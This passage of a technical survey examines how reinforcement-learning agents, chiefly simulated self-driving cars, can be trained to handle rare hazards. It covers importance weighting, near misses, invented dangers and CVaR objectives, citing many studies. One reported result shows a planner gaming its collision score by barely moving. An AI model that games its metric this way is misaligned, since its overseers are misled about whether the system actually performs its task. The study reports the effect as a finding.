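2. Run a batch of episodes under that distribution.
3. Update the policy with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, without any weights.
4. Run the new policy across the possible conditions and average its returns using their true probabilities.
5. Add the result to a statistical model that predicts the next policy's score from the sampling distribution and the current policy.

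A policy network with thousands of parameters is too large an input for such a model, so the model takes a "fingerprint" instead, a simple summary of the states the policy visits or the actions it takes.

Paul and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. An agent walked towards a cliff edge whose position varied, and falling carried a penalty of 5,000. A simulated two-legged "cheetah" had a target speed of 2, but in 2% of episodes the target was 4 and came with a large bonus. A four-legged "ant" had a 5% chance of damage that carried a large penalty if it went faster than 2.

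| Training method (median final return, ten runs) | Cliff | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint policy optimisation | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| True frequencies | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| Random choice of sampling distribution | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Every condition simulated, gradients weighted by true probability | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| OFFER | – | 1,097 | – |

Sampling at the true frequencies did badly on all three tasks, but there is less evidence that the distribution needs to be chosen in an elaborate way. On the ant task, Paul and colleagues also fixed the chance of damage at values from 30% to 70%. All of these runs learned more slowly at first but eventually matched their method. A designer who can identify the dangerous condition may do nearly as well by showing it half the time.

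### What happens without the weights?

Training without weights gave strong results even though dropping them changes the objective. At the crest, showing the vehicle in 10% of episodes without weights has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the collision penalty by 1,000. This is harmless with the usual penalty of 50,000, because slowing is already the right choice. If the penalty were 5,000, keeping speed would be better at the true frequency, but the unweighted learner would still always slow. Caution was also right on the ant task, so exaggerating the danger only made the cautious policy easier to find.

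A designer who cares mainly about safety might welcome the extra caution. But how much time the car gives up to avoid a collision would then depend on the sampling rate, which the designer chose to speed up learning.

The weights matter most when a policy has to choose one action for situations it can't tell apart, as at the crest. If the car could see the stopped vehicle, a flexible enough policy would learn to slow for it and otherwise keep its speed, whatever the sampling rate. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) addresses cases where such information is hidden. Its method, SAMPLR, selects the conditions from which the agent has most to learn, but corrects the training data to match the true distribution. In the paper's tests, this produced better policies than selection without the correction.

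*Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) cites evidence that weights have little effect on large neural networks after the early stages of training, because a large enough network can fit every example whatever its weight. The paper studies a network trained to copy an existing controller. Its evidence gives less reason to drop the weights at the crest, where no network can fit both the clear road and the stopped vehicle with a single action.

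Arief, Timmerman and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of importance weights in *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments*. They trained a simulated car among drivers whose aggressiveness depended on a single number. Two versions drew that number uniformly, but only one of them applied importance weights. The collision rate was 11% with weights and 33% without them in a synthetic test, and 13% with and 23% without at T-junctions modelled on recorded traffic. At roundabouts, however, it was higher with weights, at 18% compared with 15%.

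Training at natural frequencies gave 12%, 8% and 3% on the same tests, though those cars more often ran out of time. So the weights usually reversed the harm done by uniform sampling, but the results do not show that uniform sampling was worth using. Collisions were so common here that the learner needed little help finding them. Arief and colleagues' full method, which repeatedly shifts training towards the current policy's failures, reached 3% at the junctions and 8% at the roundabouts after three rounds.

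More recent work keeps the idea of learning where to sample but often settles for an approximate correction. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, give the sampling distribution that minimises the variance of the gradient:

$$\hat P^\star(s) \propto P(s)\,\lVert g(s)\rVert,$$

where $g(s)$ is the gradient from scenario $s$. Estimating that gradient for every scenario is impractical, so they train a small network to predict failure and sample high-scoring scenarios more often. They mix in some uniform sampling so that no scenario has zero probability. They then draw training batches from the collected data in proportion to the weights.

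In a simulated manipulation task with random pushes, the failure rate fell from 5.8% to 2.3% after 12 rounds, while training on randomly collected data gave a rate of 3.4%. He and colleagues did not test the correction and the sampling separately, so the correction's share of the gain is unknown. Reweighting also can't restore variety. In a small classification test, they replaced varied ordinary examples with varied critical ones and kept the proportions the same. Accuracy rose from 45% to 77% on unusual cases but fell from 92% to 71% on ordinary ones.

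### When importance sampling breaks down

Weights multiply over an episode, which can make them useless on long drives. Suppose a drive has 100 crests and the simulator puts a vehicle beyond each with probability 10%. A typical simulated drive then has about ten vehicles and a weight of around $10^{-26}$. In reality, 99% of drives have none, but the simulator produces such a drive only about once in 38,000 runs, with a weight of about 37,000. Almost every batch of runs is therefore useless, and the results from the occasional useful batch depend on a single drive.

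Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved a general version of this in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The number of samples needed is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the simulated distribution is from the true one. For independent events the divergences add, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the episode. One crest gives $D \approx 0.105$ and requires about 1.1 samples, while 100 crests give $D \approx 10.5$ and require about 35,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the same sample-size threshold to rare events and notes that an estimator's variance can be infinite even when the threshold is finite.

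Training makes this worse because each update changes the policy that collects the next batch. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect in language models, where a batch may miss a heavily weighted sample and reinforce the alternatives, or include it and change the model abruptly.

Milder sampling often avoids the problem. If the simulator puts a vehicle beyond one crest in 1,000, about 10% of the 100-crest drives include such a vehicle, and no weight exceeds 1.1. The designer can also treat each crest as a separate episode if what happens at one doesn't affect the next. This is much harder to justify in dense traffic, where each manoeuvre changes what every other driver does.

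The weights are correct only if they use the hazard's true probability. If the designer believes that one crest in 100,000 hides a vehicle, but the true figure is one in 10,000, the weight on those episodes is ten times too small. The average gradient becomes −0.125 instead of +1, and nearly every batch trains the car not to slow. A test in the same simulator with the same weights would contain the same error. Frank and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate the true rate from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

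REASA and OFFER can make a hazard more frequent only if someone has built it into the simulator and made it adjustable. REASA also requires the designer to name the rare event, whereas OFFER can work out which of several settings matter. In one mountain-car test, OFFER found two triggers that had to occur together.

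## Is it better to train on crashes, near misses or invented dangers?

Crashes are poor training data on their own. Real crash records are sparse, noisy and under-reported, as *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes in a discussion of crash prediction. A simulator can supply complete records in any quantity, but even a perfect record of a crash doesn't show the learner what would have worked instead.

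This hardly matters at the hill crest, where the car has only two options, so if keeping speed fails, it should slow. But suppose a car comes round a bend, meets a stopped vehicle, and can keep going, brake, swerve left or swerve right, each with probability 25%. If it keeps going and crashes, a policy gradient makes that action less likely and raises the probability of the other three by equal amounts, even if swerving left leads into oncoming traffic. The learner needs episodes in which the car braked and avoided a crash to find out that braking works.

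### What a near miss adds

Such an escape is a near miss, and its value depends on what the learner compares it with. Suppose a share $f$ of encounters with some danger end in a crash, with a penalty $C$, and the rest end in an escape with no penalty. Without a baseline, an escape has a return of zero and adds nothing to the gradient. If the baseline is the average return from that situation, $-fC$, the advantages of the two outcomes are

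$$A_{\text{crash}} = -(1-f)\,C, \qquad A_{\text{escape}} = +fC.$$

If escapes are a thousand times as common as crashes and $C$ is 50,000, a crash counts for about −49,950 and an escape for about +50, so a thousand escapes together have as much weight as one crash.

Near misses still can't replace crashes if the reward records only whether a crash happened. In a batch without a crash, every escape gets the same +50, whether the car braked in good time or swerved and got lucky. The updates from these equal rewards nearly cancel, so the policy learns almost nothing about which escape was safer.

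A reward that also reflects how close the car came to crashing is much more informative. A single batch can then show that braking left a gap of three metres and swerving a gap of 20 centimetres. But this assumes that small gaps lead to crashes, and a car that keeps large gaps everywhere may never merge. Near misses can also serve as demonstrations for a network that learns by copying successful manoeuvres.

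### The seesaw problem

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University used near misses to train self-driving cars in a method called dense learning. They published it in *Nature Communications* in 2026, after posting the code as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024). They faced what Henry Liu, who described the "curse of rarity" with Shuo Feng, calls the seesaw problem. In Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Liu explains that when engineers find a weakness and train on simulated variations of it, another side of the same problem, or an entirely new one, appears later.

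Engineers can respond to rare failures by designing a new network, which takes too much time and money, or by changing the training data. Liu argues that adding both crashes and near misses trains a car more effectively than the instinctive choice of adding only crashes, because a near miss shows the car getting through danger. Near misses also occurred about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests by Liu's group.

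The main reported result is a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility for self-driving vehicles. This figure is hard to interpret because Michigan Engineering doesn't define the measure or the baseline training method, and gives the figure as 90% in the text but "up to 90%" in a picture caption. Michigan Engineering contrasts near misses with crash data, while *Self-driving cars*, from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, one of the study's funders, contrasts them with routine driving data. A car trained mainly on routine driving should be much easier to improve on, and improving on it would not show that near misses add anything to crash data.

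A 90% cut in crashes in staged dangerous encounters would show that the car handles those encounters better. The effect on crashes per mile would also depend on how often such encounters happen on real roads and how closely the staged encounters resemble real ones.

### Dangers that leave a way out

Waiting for near misses is slow even in simulation, so many researchers train other vehicles to create dangerous situations. If these adversaries are rewarded for causing crashes, they may cause some that no driver could avoid. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that cannot escape because four vehicles are closing in from different sides. The car learns nothing useful because, as in Feng and colleagues' uncritical states, every action leads to the same result.

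When the reward records only crashes, the best level of difficulty for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an even chance of a crash. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies GRPO as the basis of most current reinforcement-learning methods for refining driving models. GRPO runs the policy several times from the same scene and compares each return with the group's average, so a group provides no signal if every run ends the same way. In a group of eight runs, the chance that some crash and others don't is 99.2% for a scene with an even chance of a crash, 7.7% for a scene with a 99% chance, and 0.8% for a scene with a one in 1,000 chance.

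Yang and colleagues aim for this middle ground by rewarding adversaries for obstructing the car without hitting it hard. On a simulated highway, an adversary earns 10 points for each frame in which it blocks the car. It loses 1.5 points per metre of distance from the car and 0.01 points per unit of impulse, a measure of how hard a collision is. There is no separate penalty for colliding, so a light bump can be worthwhile for the adversary, and some of these "near misses" are gentle crashes.

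The adversaries and the car take turns learning for 15 rounds. The adversaries collided more often each round with a car that had stopped learning. When the car trained too, it collided less often with the final adversaries, which shows that it adapted to its opponents. Yang and colleagues did not test the improved car in ordinary traffic or compare it with a car trained against crash-seeking adversaries, so the experiment can't establish that near misses were the better training data.

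### A pedestrian who was never there

Recorded drives offer a more realistic starting point. World Engine, a 2026 system, finds scenes in driving logs where a policy is prone to fail, reconstructs them, and generates new behaviour for the surrounding traffic. This description comes from *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which notes that World Engine's scenarios still derive from logged events. A team without a large fleet may have no log of the danger it cares about.

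Luo and colleagues therefore add danger to 140 real street scenes, reconstructed in three dimensions. They insert a vehicle that hides part of the road and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, becoming visible 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision would occur. Each scene has a paired control with the same vehicle but no pedestrian. A rule-based expert drives through both versions, slowing before the hidden area each time but braking further only if a pedestrian appears. The models learn by copying the expert, which avoids the noise of a policy gradient but limits them to what the expert can do.

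After five rounds of training, the share of planned paths without a collision rose from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive, a model that combines camera images with a navigation command. For a similar model, AutoVLA, it rose from 26% to 58%. Both improved mainly by slowing before the hidden area, as the hill-crest car has to learn to do. They remained poor at braking once the pedestrian appeared. ReCogDrive's score for this rose only from 0.05 to 0.19.

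The controls were essential. When Luo and colleagues retrained ReCogDrive without them, its collision score improved greatly, but it drove much worse. They also tested LAW, a planner whose original version already avoided nearly every collision by hardly moving.

| Planner | Paths without a collision | Progress when no pedestrian appears (score) |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, before training | 39% | 0.88 |
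| ReCogDrive, trained with controls | 75% | 0.67 |
| ReCogDrive, trained without controls | 94% | 0.22 |
| LAW, before training | 97% | 0.11 |
| LAW, trained with controls | 79% | 0.87 |

Without controls, every hidden area in the new training scenes had a pedestrian behind it, so driving slowly past all of them was a reasonable thing to learn. A check for unnecessary braking might not have caught the problem, because a car that is already driving slowly has little speed to lose. The rate of unnecessary braking was 5%, within the 10% that Luo and colleagues allowed when selecting models. Even with controls, ReCogDrive made less progress than it did before the new training.

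An invented danger also has no known frequency, so a designer can't calculate importance weights for it. The lack of weights matters less when a model copies an expert than when it learns from reward, because the expert's caution then determines how much time the car gives up for safety.

### Do invented dangers carry over to the road?

The scores above come from single plans at fixed moments. When the models drove through the simulated scenes, with each decision affecting what they saw next, the same training made AutoVLA worse, raising its rate of collisions with pedestrians from 36% to 75%. Two further rounds, in which the model trained on the consequences of its own driving, cut the rate to 12%. These rounds also raised the share of scenes that ReCogDrive got through safely from 43% to 86%.

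Luo and colleagues then tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, and the version trained to copy the expert did so in four. That version was moving at 2.9 metres per second when the dummy appeared, compared with 4.0 for the original, and had 3.6 seconds to react instead of 1.9. The version with the extra rounds, which was by far the best in simulation, passed safely in only two trials. They suggest that the extra rounds may have improved the first step of each plan but made the rest worse.

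With only five trials per version, chance would produce a lead of four passages to one or better about one time in ten, even if training had made no difference. The reversal between simulator and track is still a reason not to choose a model by its score on invented dangers.

### Where should the extra practice go?

Dangerous situations differ in how much the policy still has to learn from them, and the difference changes as it trains. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that most methods still use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training, and suggests that repeated loops may be essential. Luo and colleagues' method is one such loop. After each round it measures the failure rate $m(b)$ at each difficulty level $b$, and sets that level's share of the next round's scenes to

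$$q(b) = \frac{\max\{m(b),\,\epsilon\}}{\sum_{b'} \max\{m(b'),\,\epsilon\}},$$

where the small number $\epsilon$ keeps every level in use. Failure rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 10% would give shares of 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. With the same amount of training, 75% of planned paths were free of collisions when the shares changed each round, 72% when they stayed fixed after the first round, and 69% when all levels had equal shares. These are modest gains on a test set built from only 20 street scenes.

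A high failure rate can also mean that the situation is hopeless. Luo and colleagues avoid this by generating only scenes that their expert can handle. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, instead estimate how much better the policy could do. Their method, RARE, saves states that the agent has visited, regularly tests the policy from each of them, and calculates the estimated regret

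$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_{\pi}(s).$$

$E_{\pi}(s)$ is the current policy's score from state $s$, such as its chance of reaching the goal safely, and $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best score from any nearby state in earlier tests. Training restarts more often from states with high regret, or reuses experience from them more often. If no nearby state has a score yet, RARE sets $E_{\text{best}}$ to 1, so new states get priority at first, but a hopeless state loses it after one poor result.

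Unfortunately, estimated regret is also low in a state with a safe action that the policy has never found. If the car has always crashed near some bend, the best known score there is close to zero, and so is the estimated regret. RARE keeps a small chance of restarting from such states, but its rule favours skills that the policy has lost, or has in nearby states, over skills it has never had.

Gros and colleagues illustrate RARE on a racetrack where a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall and its acceleration sometimes fails. Deep Q-learning reached the finish with probability 0.5, an exploration method called Go-Explore with 0.65, and RARE with 0.74. RARE still failed about a quarter of the time, so the example is more about finding a difficult route than removing rare failures. RARE requires a simulator that can return to a saved state, or a second policy that can drive back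 to one.

Training can also focus on states where the policy's safety is uncertain. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, trained agents with PPO for 100,000 episodes, then drew a strict and a generous boundary around the states from which the policy seemed safe. A generative network proposed states that resembled those between the two boundaries, where safety was in doubt. The agents then trained for another 100,000 episodes, starting from positions that had previously led to such states.

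After this training, the statistical bounds on the chance of breaking the safety rules were 9% and 18% for a simulated four-legged robot, and 10% and 15% for a cart balancing a pole. Agents that continued training with PPO had bounds of 20% and 45% for the robot, and 21% and 43% for the cart. Another method that makes training harder in stages came close to the first results, with 9% and 24% for the robot, and 10% and 19% for the cart. Narrower bounds give a more precise estimate of the failure rate but don't necessarily mean a lower one, and all these rates are far above one in 10,000. By Prashant and Easwaran's formula, certifying a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 runs without a violation, even with a boundary that has only two adjustable parameters.

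### Practising the moments before a fall

Failures are much rarer in *BlinkMimic* (2026), where Chen trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 40 recordings of human movement. The method learns a model of the robot's physics and calculates gradients through it, which avoids much of the noise in a policy gradient. Once the robot could follow the recordings well on average, most of the remaining failures came from a single recording, in which the robot has to roll on the floor and stand up.

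The robot could learn that movement when Chen trained it on this recording alone. It failed in all 16 test runs up to iteration 1,000 and in none of 128 from iteration 1,250 onwards. When it trained on all 40 recordings, only about 1% of its practice covered the ten seconds before the difficult moment. Chen then made 10% of training episodes start in those ten seconds and saw no failures in 256 test runs. Without the change, the same training run still produced failures in 19%, 3.9% and 2.3% of tests at three late checkpoints. Repairing the recording had not helped, and neither had giving the physics model more data from the points of failure.

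Chen's final method finds such moments automatically. Every 125 iterations, it runs the policy that would be deployed through all the recordings, without the random disturbances used in training. It counts the failures in each second, spreads each count over the ten seconds before it, and directs 15% of restarts to the resulting trouble spots. Chen doesn't rely on failures from training because they occur in different places. Some movements can't be learned under the random disturbances and would keep taking up practice time, while others fail only under deployment conditions.

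In an earlier version of the system, this cut late failures in three training runs from 23, 22 and 10 to 2, 10 and 2, which met a target Chen had registered in advance. In the final version, other improvements had already removed most late failures. With this change, the total fell from 18 to 9, or from about one in 430 test runs to one in 850, but one of the three training runs went from no failures to eight. Chen concludes that three runs are too few to establish an effect in that version. The earlier result is therefore the better evidence that a rare failure can come from too little practice in the relevant situations.

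Restarting more often near a failure doesn't immediately give the learner proportionally more practice there. When a trouble spot was new, it received 18% of restarts but supplied only 2.5% of the situations the policy learned from, because the store was still full of old experience. That share took about 400 iterations to catch up. Prioritised replay, which reuses surprising experiences more often, was among the changes that did not shorten Chen's training.

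### What happens to everything else?

Training on dangerous situations leaves less time for ordinary ones, and He and colleagues' classification test showed that this can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. Most of these methods therefore reserve part of the training for normal experience. Chen leaves 85% of restarts to the usual sampling, part of which is uniform. RARE shifts practice back to the normal starting positions when performance from them drops. Luo and colleagues mix in real driving data and reject any model whose prediction error on ordinary scenes rises by more than 10%. Over five rounds, ReCogDrive's error rose by 3% and AutoVLA's fell by 13%.

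Luo and colleagues also tested whether a new danger would displace an old one, as in the seesaw problem. They took the models that had learned about hidden pedestrians and trained them for four more rounds to stop at stop signs. The models largely kept the pedestrian skill. ReCogDrive's share of collision-free paths fell from 77% to 67% midway but recovered to 73%, and AutoVLA's fell by only one percentage point. The new skill was affected more, as both models learned it less well than they did without the pedestrian training first. ReCogDrive stopped correctly at 36% of stop signs instead of 67%, and AutoVLA at 60% instead of 90%.

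## Does training on the worst outcomes solve the problem?

A designer can change the objective the learner maximises instead of the situations it trains on. The usual choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha = 5\%$, only the worst 50 of every 1,000 episodes count.

### The gradient of the worst outcomes

Let $\nu_\alpha$ be the $\alpha$-quantile, the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest. If returns vary continuously, CVaR is $\mathbb{E}[G \mid G \le \nu_\alpha]$. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived its gradient. A small change in the policy makes each bad return more or less likely, and it also moves $\nu_\alpha$. The share of episodes below $\nu_\alpha$ has to stay at $\alpha$, which determines how far the quantile moves. Substituting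 that into the derivative gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[(G - \nu_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;\Big|\; G \le \nu_\alpha\Big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient restricted to the worst episodes, with $\nu_\alpha$ as the baseline. Here the baseline can't be just any constant. Tamar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large if $\nu_\alpha$ is not subtracted.

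In practice, the algorithm runs a batch of $M$ episodes, sorts their returns, and takes the $\alpha M$-th lowest as its estimate of $\nu_\alpha$. It then averages over the episodes with returns at or below that value. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$. The original proof assumes continuous returns. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) extends the formula to discrete returns, such as those at the hill crest.

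### The worst 5% at the hill crest

At $q = 0.5$, the car slows on almost all of the worst 5% of approaches. Only one in 1,000 of these approaches ends in a collision, but that is enough to bring their average down to −51.

In a batch of 1,000 episodes without a collision, the worst 50 all return −1. The estimated quantile is also −1, so $G - \nu_\alpha$ is zero for each of them and the gradient is zero. A single collision contributes 49,999 × 0.5 / 50, or about 500.

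| Objective, at $q = 0.5$ with batches of 1,000 | Batch with no collision | Batch with one collision | Average | Noise-to-signal ratio, one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −0.25 | +24.75 | +1 | 31,000 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0 | +500 | +25 | 20,000 |

The new objective helps because collision-free batches no longer push the car towards keeping its speed. Nothing undoes the effect of a collision, and gradient clipping can't reverse the average update. But 95% of batches still contain no collision, and these now contribute nothing to learning. The noise-to-signal ratio falls by only about a third.

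With CVaR, the penalty also needs less careful tuning. Always slowing becomes the best policy once the penalty exceeds $\alpha/p = 500$, compared with 10,000 for the expected return, because averaging over only the worst 5% of outcomes multiplies the weight of a collision by 20. The learner may still fail to find that policy. With a penalty of 9,000, training pushes a car that slows on fewer than 5% of approaches towards never slowing, because every approach on which it slows falls in the worst 5%.

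### Discarded data and "blindness to success"

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identifies two defects in this method. First, it wastes data, since the learner discards 95% of its episodes when $\alpha = 5\%$ and 99% when $\alpha = 1\%$. Second, it causes what the paper calls blindness to success, in which a learner that trains only on its worst episodes doesn't learn from the ones in which it did something right.

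The main example is a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal worth 16 points. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The short path is better on average, but the long path does better in the worst 5% of episodes.

An agent trained on the worst 5% of its episodes soon learned to avoid the guard, and at one stage it took the long path in up to half its training episodes. Those successes were never among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches were all ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the goal. These episodes all had a return of −32, so the gradient vanished, and the final policy never reached the goal.

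| Training method | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the repair described below | 2 | −7 |

Learning the whole distribution of returns instead of a single expected value doesn't avoid the problem. When Greenberg and colleagues trained such a method on the worst 5%, it also scored −32 on both measures.

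They call a flat stretch at the bottom of the distribution a tail barrier. Suppose the worst 25% of a policy's episodes all have the same return and the learner uses the worst 5%. To get a nonzero gradient, it needs a batch in which at least 95% of episodes score above the barrier, when on average only 75% do. If the barrier covers a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of episodes, the chance that this happens at least once in $n$ updates with batches of $N$ episodes is at most

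$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With batches of 400, the chance of an escape is below one in ten million, even over a million updates. Larger batches make an escape less likely because their composition varies less.

The hill crest example also has a barrier if the designer makes $\alpha$ very small to focus on collisions. If $\alpha$ is one in 100,000 and the car collides once every 20,000 approaches, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of approaches consists entirely of collisions, each returning −50,000. Slowing slightly more often doesn't change that, so the true gradient is zero even though the car still collides.

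### Starting mild and seeking out hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' fix, CeSoR, has two parts. The first, soft risk, starts with $\alpha = 1$, so that training uses every episode, and lowers $\alpha$ steadily to its target value over the first 80% of training. This lets the policy learn from its successful episodes early on.

The second part uses the cross-entropy method to find difficult conditions. The designer supplies a few adjustable settings, such as the chance that the guard is present. After each batch, the sampler refits these settings to the episodes with the worst returns, so that similar conditions become more likely. It draws at least a fifth of each batch from the original distribution, in case the dangerous conditions change as the policy improves, and uses importance weights to correct for the rest. If the sampler could draw exactly from the worst fraction $\alpha$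 of episodes, the variance of the gradient would fall by at least a factor of $1/\alpha$, which would make up for the discarded data.

The agent needed both parts to solve the maze. With soft risk alone, it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone, it still failed to learn from its successes. With both, its low returns came from bad luck instead of bad choices, and it learned to take the long path.

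Greenberg and colleagues also trained a car to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds. The lead driver chose a new manoeuvre 20 times per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of being an emergency stop, so about 4% of episodes contained one. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. Its car kept a longer distance and avoided the rare accidents that still happened with an ordinary policy gradient. The plain CVaR method did worse than the ordinary policy gradient, even on the worst 1% of episodes.

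In a third task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, with a sudden peak in demand about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% lower than the ordinary method's and 17% lower than the plain CVaR method's. CeSoR usually kept five servers and added more during a peak, while the plain CVaR method paid for eight all the time.

CeSoR would work poorly at the hill crest. Its sampler is designed to reproduce the worst 5% of episodes, but so few of those are collisions that even a perfect sampler would include the stopped vehicle in only about 0.1% of episodes at $q = 0.5$. The sampler might not reach even that rate, because 96% of batches of 400 contain no stopped vehicle at the natural rate, and refitting to such a batch would push the vehicle's probability towards zero. As with REASA, the designer would have to know about the hazard and make it common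 from the start.

### Mixing two policies

The other repairs don't need to control the simulator's conditions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution often matters only in some places. On an empty motorway, a careful driver and an ordinary one do much the same thing. Their method, MIX, therefore combines two policies:

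$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,\pi^{n}(a \mid s).$$

The policy $\pi^n$ maximises the expected return and learns from all past episodes. The CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$, which sets how often the agent uses $\pi'$ in each state. Because $\pi^n$ helps the agent reach the goal, the worst returns rise and the tail is no longer flat.

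In a small maze, the plain CVaR gradient was zero most of the time, while MIX learned the safer path. MIX gave $\pi'$ a high weight only near the start, where the two paths split. In two simulated walking tasks, Luo, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the reward on one side of the starting point. The agent trained with MIX learned to move away from that side, while the one trained with plain CVaR barely moved. On Greenberg and colleagues' driving task, CeSoR did slightly better than MIX, which Luo, Pan and colleagues attribute to CeSoR's control over the leading car.

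At the crest, $\pi^n$ would have to learn from the same few collisions as everything else, and before the first collision, it would learn not to slow down.

### Capping good returns

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but replace its return $G$ with $\min(G, c)$, so any return above the cap $c$ counts as $c$. They prove that if $c$ equals the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the average capped return also has the best CVaR. No policy can have a higher average return over its worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes than the best-CVaR policy, and each remaining episode counts for at most $c$. The best-CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy with the same average capped return must reach them too.

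The designer doesn't know the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves it gradually towards the current policy's $\alpha$-quantile. The cap never falls below a minimum, which the designer usually sets just above the score of a policy that does nothing. The minimum prevents the cap from settling on a flat tail.

In a harder version of the guarded maze, Return Capping found the best CVaR policy in all six runs. A version of PPO trained on the worst 5% found it in two, and the plain CVaR gradient found it in none. In a simpler maze, Return Capping needed about half as much experience as the PPO version. But setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value worked badly in both mazes, because the agent settled on the short path before discovering the long one.

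In a simulated moon landing, Mead and colleagues added a large but unpredictable bonus for landing on the right. Return Capping learned to land safely on the left, but only after ordinary training had supplied a suitable minimum. MIX ended up with the ordinary policy. The comparison may be unfair to MIX, because it used an ordinary policy trained beforehand, and Luo, Pan and colleagues had already found that doing so gave poor results on a similar task.

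At the crest, the safest policy always slows and gets a return of −1, so the correct cap is −1. Keeping speed on a clear road then also counts as −1. In a batch without a collision, every capped return is therefore −1, and the learner again has no differences to learn from.

### Raising the quantiles directly

CVaR is also the average of all the quantiles from 0 to $\alpha$. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this to add a second term to the objective:

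$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\nu_\beta\big].$$

The two terms are equal, so the weight $\omega$ doesn't change which policy is best. It does affect learning, because a learner can estimate quantiles step by step. A network predicts several quantiles of the future return from each state and trains on every episode, good or bad. The algorithm picks a quantile level at the start of each episode and updates that level as rewards arrive. It reinforces actions whose results exceed the prediction at that level.

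Luo and Delage tested the method on a maze, a moon landing and a balancing task, with only 20 episodes per update. It was the only method that almost always landed on the safe side, and it settled on the safer path in the maze, which Return Capping did not do in every run. However, in the maze they used the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly. They also leave open whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

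Rare collisions can easily fall below the lowest quantile the network tracks. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at 0.5%. For a car at the crest with $q = 0.5$, that quantile is −1 whether the car collides once in 20,000 approaches or never. Tracking a one-in-20,000 failure would take about 10,000 quantiles.

### How rare were the hazards in these tests?

| Method | Must control the simulator's conditions | Rarest hazard in its tests |
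|---|---|---|
| CeSoR | Yes | Peak in demand, in about one episode in 72 |
| MIX | No | Emergency stop, in about 4% of episodes |
| Return Capping | No | Guard, in 20% of episodes |
| Quantile gradients | No | Random reward on every visit to a region |

None of these hazards is nearly as rare as one in 10,000. Even the peak in demand would occur five or six times in a batch of 400 full episodes, whereas a stopped vehicle would appear in about one in 25 such batches. Luo and Delage say that designing test tasks with a clear and practically relevant kind of risk is a research problem in itself.

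In all three of CeSoR's tests, the hazard was also more common than the fraction $\alpha$ that the learner trained on, so every one of the worst episodes could contain a guard, an emergency stop or a peak. At the crest, the stopped vehicle is 500 times rarer than an $\alpha$ of 5%, so most of the worst episodes are harmless. Lowering $\alpha$ to one in 10,000 would leave a single episode in the tail of a batch of 10,000. That episode's return would also be the quantile, so the gradient would be zero.

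### Extrapolating from milder losses

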